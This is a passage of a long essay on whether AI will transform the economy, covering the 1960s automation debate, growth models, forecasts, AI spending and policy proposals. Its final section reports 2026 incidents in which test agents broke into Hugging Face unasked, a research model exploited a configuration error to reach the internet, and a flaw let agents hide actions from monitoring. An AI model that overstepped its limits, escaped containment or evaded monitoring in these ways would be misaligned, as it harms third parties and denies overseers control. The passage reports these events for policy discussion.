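New companies have less to write off, and power companies in the 1910s found it easier to sell motors to firms that were building new plants. A new law firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and older rivals may have to follow or lose clients. How fast this happens depends largely on how quickly clients switch and whether the law allows such firms to open. Arizona's experience suggests that new kinds of firm can multiply within three years of a state permitting them, though 136 businesses are still very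 few for a whole state.

Alexander also disputes that AI must learn from practice as slowly as self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. He says that teenagers learn to drive in a few months and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If AI could learn from as little experience as people do, the wait for data would mostly disappear. He is right that no law of nature sets the present pace of learning, but he offers no evidence that AI will soon learn consequential work from so few examples. Even if it did, it would still need someone's permission to practise.

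The comparison with electricity is strongest where the delay comes from permission, physical equipment or a contest between two sides, and weakest where it comes from a shortage of skilled help. Software needs few permits and little new equipment, so it should be one of the first places where AI's spread differs from electricity's. Autocomplete raised developers' releases by about 10%, and the full set of tools raised them by 30%. If AI learns to review and launch software as well as it writes code, releases should start to catch up with commits.

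## How much growth and work would change

If AI spreads through the economy, output might rise by 1% in a decade or grow tenfold, and either way, people could have more work or less. Economists argued over both questions in the 1960s, when computers were new and American unemployment was persistently high.

### The automation dispute of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, warned that computers would break the link between jobs and incomes. It expected "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines, to yield almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Most people relied on a job for their income, and without one they could not buy what the machines produced. The committee therefore wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right.

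The committee supported this with figures. Output per hour had grown more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. A machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% through the early 1960s, and the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count.

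The sociologist Daniel Bell answered in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He complained that people argued from striking examples when they should look at the whole economy. Output per hour had grown 3% a year since the war, compared with 2% before it, but the biggest gains were on farms, where surplus workers had left for the factories. In manufacturing, output per hour had grown only 2.5% a year. A survey of 1,325,000 federal employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and at most 2% of those, or about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

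Bell blamed unemployment on weak demand. If 70 million workers become 3% more productive each year, customers have to buy 3% more or about 2.1 million workers are no longer needed. The baby boom was about to add another 1.5 million workers a year. Spending had not grown fast enough to employ everyone, and Bell wanted the government to make up the difference by building housing, transport and schools.

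In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, Ben Seligman objected that output had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. He thought mature industries such as cars and steel could not sell enough extra goods to rehire their displaced workers.

Later events supported Bell. By May 1966, after a large tax cut and with spending on the Vietnam War rising, unemployment had fallen below 4%. Companies had kept buying computers, so computers could not have been the main reason unemployment was high in 1963.

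Congress had meanwhile created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with Bell and Robert Solow among its 14 members. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that technology caused much of the country's unemployment. Before it appeared, Bell wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the commission's evidence suggested technologies not yet in use would matter little to the economy before 1975, and those still unknown would not matter before 1985. Like the committee, the commission recommended a minimum income for families, though it did not think work was disappearing.

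The commission did worry about people with little education, and as Akst (2013) recounts in *Automation Anxiety*, that worry was well founded. Between 1969 and 2009, the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell 28% after inflation, and those of men without a high school diploma fell 66%, partly because many stopped working altogether. Technology was not the only cause, since trade and competition from new workers also contributed, but the decline shows that a large group can do badly for forty years even when the economy has plenty of jobs overall.

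### How Simon held both views

Herbert Simon predicted with Newell in 1958 that a machine would become chess champion within ten years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But he expected no economic upheaval. According to Bell, he called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative.

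Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. He wrote that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Suppose bookkeepers and stenographers both earn $3 an hour. An hour of computer time then replaces $3,000 worth of bookkeeping or $300 worth of dictation. If the computer costs $500 an hour to run, the firm uses it for bookkeeping and keeps its stenographers, although the machine is far better at both jobs. If the cost falls to $50 an hour, the stenographers lose their jobs too. Simon's two forecasts are therefore compatible, because a machine that can do any job may still cost too much to use for every job.

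In a 1960 paper, Simon predicted that people in 1985 would keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, in flexible use of the senses and hands, and in using their legs to take those abilities wherever they were needed. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that these predictions held up remarkably well. Simon's predictions about what machines would be able to do were much less accurate.

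His book also contains a short argument that technology raises wages, which Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) reconstructs. Picture an economy that produces only grain, which people can eat or plant as seed. Growing a bushel takes *a* hours of work and *b* bushels of seed. If w is the hourly wage in bushels and r is the interest rate on borrowed seed, competition brings the cost of a bushel to one bushel:

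w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose producing a bushel takes half an hour of labour and half a bushel of seed, and the interest rate is 10%. The wage is then 0.9 bushels an hour, because half an hour's wage (0.45) plus the seed with interest (0.55) equals one bushel. Now suppose a new method takes half the labour (a = 0.25) but more seed (b = 0.65). If the interest rate stays at 10%, the wage rises to 1.14 bushels an hour. Workers receive the whole gain, because lenders still get only 10%.

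Wages can fall only if the new method makes capital so scarce that interest rates jump. In this example the rate would have to exceed about 19%, and at 22% the wage would be 0.83 bushels. Simon thought savers would supply enough capital to prevent that. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll said he and two colleagues get a different result when the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to the interest rate. The argument also assumes that every method needs some labour.

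The economist Robert Heilbroner, a member of the Triple Revolution committee, doubted that people would want to buy so much. Simon had predicted an average family income of $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended the trend to $112,000 in the 2040s and said nobody could spend it unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that he had great respect for people's ability to find reasonable ways of spending $112,000, and that the problems of his generation and the next would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

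He was right about scarcity, partly because the economy grew less than he predicted. Although he expected no upheaval, he thought computers would make people much richer than they did. Akst notes that $28,000 is equivalent to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, far more than the average American family earned.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known case against this optimism in 1983. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War and about 3 million horses by 1960.

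Comparative advantage applied to horses too. Every farm had some job that a horse did relatively best, but that job was often worth less than the hay the horse ate. By the same principle, people will always have something useful to do, but it may not pay enough to cover the rent.

Simon had discussed horses himself in the first chapter of his book. According to Digitopoly, he thought they differed from people in supply, because farmers bred fewer horses when demand for them fell, whereas the number of people does not follow the demand for labour in that way. People can also vote and own shares. Those are good reasons to expect that people would not share the horses' fate, but not that their wages would be high.

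A better reply is that people can learn new jobs and horses could not. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But the machines of those decades could not learn new jobs either. A tractor could replace a farmhand, but it could not also do his next job at a car factory or an insurance office. An AI system that learned new work as quickly and cheaply as people do could take over those jobs too, so the long record of new jobs is weak evidence about what would happen in that case.

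### Acemoglu's estimate

Most economists who forecast AI's effects assume nothing so drastic. Daron Acemoglu produced the most cited low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result: when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly

share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Four inputs give the two numbers.

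| Input | Value | Where Acemoglu got it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 19.9% | Ratings of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, one on writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%) |
| Labour's share of the costs | about 53% | National statistics |

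The first two figures multiply to 4.6% of output, and the last two to a cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying those results gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then reduced the total to about 0.5%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and many others are harder. Allowing for extra investment, he estimated that national output would rise by about 1% over the decade. If every household's income rose by the same percentage, one earning $80,000 would have about $800 more a year by the end of the decade.

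The arithmetic is sound, so the estimate is only as good as the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 80% of the exposed work is worth automating | 16% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Half of all work is exposed as well | 40% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Labour costs also fall by 60% | 40% | 32% | 12.8% |

The last row comes to about 1.2% a year, which would roughly double recent American productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into the same formula in 2024 and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's figure is at the bottom of that range, and quoting it without its inputs hides how much the estimate depends on them.

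The 23% is the weakest of the four figures. It comes from a technology that typically required each firm to build and train its own system, and many jobs were too small to justify the expense. Language models come ready-made, so a firm can try one on a new task the same day. The 19.9% also looks low now. Tawil points out that the researchers who rated the tasks also considered software that people might build around the models. With that software included, more than 46% of workers could do at least half of their tasks faster.

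Later systems have cast doubt on the 27% too, but it is harder to say how far off it is. The two experiments used ChatGPT in its first months and an even older assistant. On OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks that take professionals an average of seven hours, judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system in March 2026 finished about 4% of them to a professional standard. Stronger models have come out since, but the gap between the two tests shows how much the results depend on the choice of task. Another reason for caution is that AI tools raised software developers' output of code far more than their releases.

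Acemoglu left out any contribution from AI to scientific discovery because he did not expect one large enough to matter within ten years. METR's findings at Anthropic and the recent proofs in mathematics make that omission harder to defend than it was in 2024. But a discovery has to become a product before it raises productivity, and that may not happen before his ten-year period ends in 2034.

Even if AI did 4.6% of tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%, too little for a boom. Forecasts of very fast growth assume that AI takes over nearly all work.

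### Models in which growth explodes

In an ordinary economy, machines need people. A farm with one driver gains a great deal from its first tractor and almost nothing from its third. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote in 2017, shows what happens when that stops being true. If machines can do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy grows at

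growth rate = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the output from each dollar of machines and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 20%, d at 5% and A at one third, growth is 1.7% a year. If machines become twice as productive, it rises to 8.3%, and if they double again, to 21.7%.

Full automation alone would therefore speed up growth gradually. If A improved by 1% a year, it would take about 70 years to double. In the three economists' model, growth accelerates much faster when machines also do the research, because A then improves at an increasing rate. This is the self-improvement loop applied to the whole economy, and it also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

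Full automation also removes the assumption behind Simon's optimism about wages. Suppose a machine in the grain economy turns 0.8 bushels of seed into a bushel with no labour. Anyone with seed can now earn 25%, so nobody will lend it for less, and at that interest rate employers using either of the earlier methods can pay only 0.75 bushels an hour. Output could grow by up to 25% a year even though wages would be lower than before the machine existed.

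Tom Davidson made a historical argument for such growth in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build more AI systems, which then produce both goods and ideas. Davidson defined explosive growth as 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate. At that pace the world economy would double in less than three years instead of 23. He put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%.

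Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to this argument in 2023, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought few were likely to be decisive. They still considered high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how far land, energy and materials would hold production back.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming explosion in economic growth. If one were coming, productivity growth should be speeding up, owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income, and computers and software should be a growing share of that capital. Most of his tests did not find these signs. A few indicators were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that on past trends the explosion was around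 a century away.

Nordhaus used data from before language models became useful, so we can't infer much about 2026 from his results. His tests are still valuable because anyone with the national accounts can use them to look for signs of a transformation. They may miss its early stages, though, because an economy can look ordinary until quite late in the process.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

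Suppose the economy consists of two equal groups of tasks, and output is the harmonic mean of what they produce:

output = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y)

If x and y both start at 1, output is 1. If AI can then do the first group of tasks in unlimited amounts, 1/x falls to zero and output rises to 2. It stops there because the second group still produces the same amount as before. If AI can do 90% of the tasks instead of half, output can rise tenfold.

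Both results assume that the people who did the automated tasks do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the limits would be much higher.

| Share of tasks automated | Most that output can grow if displaced workers stay idle | Most that output can grow if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
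| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of all tasks no more than doubles output when displaced workers stay idle, while going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output tenfold. Acemoglu's estimate belongs above the top row of this table, and the explosive models belong below the bottom one. They don't really conflict, because his estimate covers the case where AI does a few more tasks and the explosive models cover the case where it does nearly all of them. People who disagree about growth mostly disagree about how much work AI will be able to take over, and by when.

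The table gives limits but doesn't show how quickly they might be reached. A tenfold rise over ten years means growth of 26% a year. Over fifty years, it means 4.7% a year, a rate South Korea exceeded for decades.

Farming is the classic example of how bottlenecks work. It employed about 40% of Americans in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because each farmer produces so much more. Farming also shrank to about 1% of the economy, as spending shifted to things that had not become so much cheaper, such as medical care. Aghion and his co-authors conclude more generally that growth depends more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy already does well.

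The harmonic mean assumes that the two groups are poor substitutes for each other. If the first group produces 100 times as much while the second stays the same, output rises to 1.98. If the groups were better substitutes, with an elasticity of 2 instead of 0.5, it would rise to about 30. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity below 0.5 in software, so the bottleneck there was tighter than in this example. Whether it stays that tight depends on whether AI learns the human steps too.

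### A bet on the 2020s

Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson have bet on a more modest version of the dispute. Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, thinks no later invention has matched electricity, running water and the car, and expects slow growth to continue. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks firms' investments in AI will raise productivity after a delay, as their investments in electric motors did. On the website Long Bets, he bet Gordon that American labour productivity outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The $400 at stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

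Official figures up to the end of 2025 put the average at roughly 1.9%, so Brynjolfsson was narrowly ahead. He would win if growth averaged about 1.7% over the remaining four years. A recession or a routine revision of the data could reverse his lead. The pandemic also distorted the first two years, because average output per hour rose when millions of low-paid workers lost their jobs.

A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the productivity growth. Tawil reports that Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, a former White House economist, already see AI's influence in the productivity statistics, but new businesses and more flexible work could explain some of the growth. The bet also barely tests whether AI will cause explosive growth, because an economy whose productivity grows 1.8% a year for ten years ends up only about 3% more productive than one growing at 1.5%.

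### Why capability does not settle the number of jobs

Tawil sorts forecasts about work into three groups, based on when they predict AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they predict the economy will create new jobs.

| Camp | When AI does many tasks reliably | Creation of new jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek |
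| The patient | After more than 10 years | Moderate | Narayanan and Kapoor, Acemoglu |
| The excited | No common view | Strong | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has fairly similar expectations of the technology itself, but he predicts record growth in jobs and wages. Autor, an economist at MIT, says that AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well, but he does not predict that it will.

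The arguments of the 1960s fit the same scheme. The Triple Revolution committee was alarmed, while Bell was patient. Simon made the boldest forecast of what machines would be able to do but was confident that people would still have work, so his position looks contradictory to anyone who assumes that capability alone determines the outcome.

Whether AI creates jobs depends first on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose a consultancy sells 100 reports a year at $500 each, and each takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour. AI halves the time per report, and the price falls to $250. If customers now order 150 reports, the firm needs 750 hours of work instead of 1,000, and somebody loses a job. If they order 250, it needs 1,250 hours and has to hire. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and software is almost limitless. Tawil is less sure about law, since firms might not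 become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. Seligman had made the same objection about cars and steel.

He had a point about some industries. When a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, its customers do not buy four times as many groceries. After the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving collapsed. But Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 and increased their staff by 23%, because they used it to make new products. That result is encouraging for people at such firms, but it is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because some of the new business may have come from rivals who then cut jobs.

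Customers who save money on one thing also spend it on another, and the excited expect much of it to go to therapists, builders, restaurants and others whose work is hard to automate. The alarmed reply that AI companies and their customers may reinvest the savings in more automation. Even if enough new jobs appear, a laid-off paralegal may not be able to take one in construction. Economists disagree about whether AI has already reduced hiring of young workers.

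The two questions stay separate only as long as people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than machines. If AI could do every new task at lower cost as soon as somebody thought of it, companies would meet rising demand with more data centres and robots instead of hiring people. The remaining jobs would be those where customers want a human being or the law requires one.

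## How the dispute became a practical matter

For decades, people could disagree about AI and still make the same decisions. That has changed since about 2015, as AI has improved and companies, governments and households have come to face long-term commitments whose value depends on which view is right.

### When a disagreement about the future matters for a decision

Two sisters can disagree about whether people will ever settle on Mars and still buy the same car. A disagreement about the future matters for a decision only when three conditions hold together:

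- the best action differs between the views;
- the event may happen within the life of the commitment;
- the commitment is costly to undo.

The break-even probability combines these conditions in one number, L ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from acting if the transformative view is right and L is the loss if it is wrong.

For example, a bookkeeper who rents an office for herself and three employees might have to choose between a ten-year lease at $30,000 a year and a yearly rental at $33,000. She expects that, if the transformative view is right, AI will take over their work within three years and she will no longer need the office.

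In that case the long lease would leave her owing seven more years of rent, or $210,000. Renting by the year avoids this but costs an extra $9,000 over the first three years, so G is $201,000. If the transformative view is wrong, renting by the year costs her an extra $3,000 a year for ten years, so L is $30,000. The break-even probability is 30,000 ÷ 231,000, or 13%.

| Change to the example | G | Break-even probability |
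|---|---|---|
| None | $201,000 | 13% |
| AI takes over the work after eight years, not three | $36,000 | 45% |
| The long lease lets her leave early for one year's rent | $21,000 | 59% |
| She would keep the office for other work anyway | none | renting by the year never pays |

Her decision depends on the chance that AI will empty her office within three years, which is lower than the chance that the transformative view is right. If she thinks the view has a 30% chance of being right, and that AI would then have a one-in-three chance of emptying her office in that time, the overall chance is 10%, and she should sign the long lease.

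Nobody can calculate such probabilities from past cases, because there are none. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that estimates of the risk that AI wipes out humanity are too unreliable to inform policy. But the bookkeeper still has to judge whether the chance is below 13%, because only then is the long lease the better choice. She doesn't need an exact figure. If her range is 20 to 60%, every number in it rules out the long lease. If it is 5 to 30%, it includes numbers on both sides of 13%, so the formula doesn't settle the choice, and she might do better to ask the landlord for a cheap way out of the lease. The objection has more force against governments, because they impose their estimates on people who don't share them.

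### Why the belief changed little in 1975 or 2008

In 1975, a reader who believed I. J. Good would have expected an ultraintelligent machine by about 2000, too late to affect a decision such as whether to sign a ten-year lease. Herbert Simon had predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but he expected no economic upheaval, so his readers had little reason to change their plans.

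By 2008, the predicted dates for human-level AI had come close enough that it could arrive during people's careers. Kurzweil predicted it by 2029, when someone aged 25 in 2008 would be 46. But it was hard to say what someone who believed this should do differently. No product did a bookkeeper's job, few employers wanted specialists in advanced AI, and nobody knew which work machines would take over first. Waiting also carried little risk, because better evidence was likely to arrive before most choices became hard to reverse.

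Deferring to experts would have led to the same inaction. Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply skeptical of optimism like Kurzweil's.

### From philosophers to companies

Donors and researchers were the first people to act on the transformative view in any number. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, and Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk endorsed it. Bostrom based his timeline on expert surveys, which suggested that human-level machines would arrive by about the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt that these surveys were independent evidence. In one, fewer than a third of the people asked replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

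In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research. Two years later the foundation Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. Both sums were large for the field, though tiny relative to the economy.

A few people also changed careers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than he could directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he was working on the risks by 2016 and kept asking himself whether he should be in the field at all. All three conditions held for him years before they held for most people.

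OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the argument reached governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. In late May the Center for AI Safety issued a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini describe how, less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the statement with proposals for the global governance of AI. They point out that he treated it as the common view of experts, although experts were deeply divided.

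The rival essays of April 2025 gave each side a text to cite, and by 2026 some writers thought that most other arguments about AI depended on this one. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent policy disputes are really about whether AI is "normal". The publisher Tim O'Reilly and his colleague Mike Loukides said much the same about jobs and investment in an essay that Belshaw excerpted in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*. They expect an outcome between the two sides' predictions, such as AI that matches people at coding and text but remains an ordinary technology for physical work.

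### The money at stake

After the first quarter, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. That is over $5,000 for every household in the United States. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune), and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE). Most of the increase is for AI, though the four companies also build for other uses.

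Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's stock market listing documents, reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Part-year figures in such documents are normally unaudited.

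OpenAI's figures, also unaudited, are harder to interpret. Its finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a company that earned $1 billion in December and $6 billion over the year could report $12 billion. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion, so the two companies probably had similar revenue by the autumn.

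Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. Most of the loss came from changes in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and of similar contracts. The loss from operations in the third quarter was $567 million.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. At the third quarter's pace, the company would need about 13 years to bring in that much revenue. The commitments are easy to meet if revenue keeps multiplying, but they could be ruinous if AI spreads as slowly as electric motors did. However, the money falls due over many years, and a company in trouble can sometimes renegotiate.

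Neither the spending nor the revenue shows which view is right. Investors also put large sums into railways and electricity, and O'Reilly and Loukides note that every great build-out of that kind began with a bubble. They expect AI chips to lose their value quickly and new power stations to last. But the spending affects people who never took a side in the dispute. Electricity customers, for example, compete with data centres for power, and O'Reilly and Loukides say this competition is already pushing up prices.

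### When experts expect advanced AI

Experts differ by more than twenty years on when the change may come, and the date determines whether it falls within the life of a commitment. Some of the earliest dates come from people at AI companies. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Todd extrapolates from recent trends. The most distant dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026.

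| Who | Date | What they expect by then |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Perhaps 2028 | AI that is better than people at essentially everything |
| Clark | 60% chance by 2028 | AI that builds its own successors |
| Todd | 2029 or 2030 on current trends, 2027 or 2028 if progress accelerates | Something like artificial general intelligence, and an intelligence explosion |
| Three *AI 2027* authors | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | AI that does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply |
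| Superforecasters on the panel | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Experts on the panel | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | The same |

The two groups disagree about the speed of progress, and differences in definition don't explain the gap. The panel's definition is easier to meet than Amodei's because it leaves out physical work, yet the panel's dates are about twenty years later.

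The panel's dates also make such AI seem closer than the panel expected, because they assume it arrives this century, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% only later.

Both ends of the range deserve some suspicion. Amodei and Clark run a company that benefits when people expect powerful AI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Superforecasters also did badly at predicting AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad.

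The disagreement matters most for commitments of medium length. Hardly any of these forecasters would tell the bookkeeper to worry about a lease that ends in six months. Someone aged 25 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2066, and even the panel's experts give advanced AI a large chance of arriving before then. But a ten-year lease runs to 2036, which is later than every date in the first four rows and earlier than those in the last two. On the ordinary-technology view, such AI could also take many more years after it arrives to affect her office.

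### What each view asks of governments

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor set out their advice to governments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were replying to Thompson, who accepts their argument about jobs but rejects their argument about safety, because a hospital needs years to adopt AI but a criminal can use it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow diffusion gives no protection against attackers, so their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up with them.

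They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it does three things:

- it restricts people because of harm that somebody predicts, before any harm has occurred;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

Strict limits on who may have powerful AI would score high on this scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would fail. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to a degree, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict more and more of what companies and researchers may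 publish. The American government tried similar restrictions on encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead. Governments would pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. To protect against biological attack, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the plan's main weakness is its need for laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies, all of which the American federal government handles badly.

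Many people who hold the transformative view want governments to slow the most advanced work. Amodei (2026) proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with governments such as China's. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

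The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety. Auditors would check that they did, and the companies would have to publish the resulting code and findings, which would discourage them from using that computing for secret work on better models. The government would measure how capable the models had become and adjust the minimum accordingly.

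The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay deals mainly with misuse by outsiders, and slowing the leading companies does little about that if everyone else is only months behind. Amodei worries just as much about companies losing control of their own systems. More time before the next system can reduce that risk even if rivals catch up, provided they are careful too. If they aren't, a delay lets them take the lead, so the case for slowing is much stronger if rivals slow down too.

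A person's view of AI also does not settle which policies they support. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about what AI is but may be right about what to do. Its reason is that AI is so powerful that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up.

*Radical Optionality* proposes measures that make sense under both views. It assumes a real possibility of AI as important as the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what that AI would be like. It recommends that governments build the expertise and institutions they would need to act, and decide later how to use them. By the break-even formula, if such preparation cost $1 billion and prevented $50 billion of damage in the transformative case, it would be worth funding at any probability of that case above 2%. This calculation leaves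 out the risk that governments may use new powers for other purposes, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want advocates of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies began to act before any legislature did. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

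In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. METR and Redwood Research had found more in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

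Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which METR's assessment of Anthropic supported two months later. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, so his fear is specific enough to check, though if no such attack happens, it might mean either that he was wrong or that the precautions worked.

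Someone who sees AI as ordinary technology can read the same events differently. Airlines ground a type of aircraft after an accident, repair it and fly it again, and nobody concludes that aviation has become uncontrollable. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that phrases such as "rogue agency" make faulty software sound like a scheming mind. Sinha also notes that alarm about AI safety has taken over public debate about once a year since the open letter of March 2023. An 11-day stop to fix security holes fits this reading well. Unlike an aircraft, however, an AI system may look for ways out of its confinement, and ordinary testing may not be enough for a system that does this.

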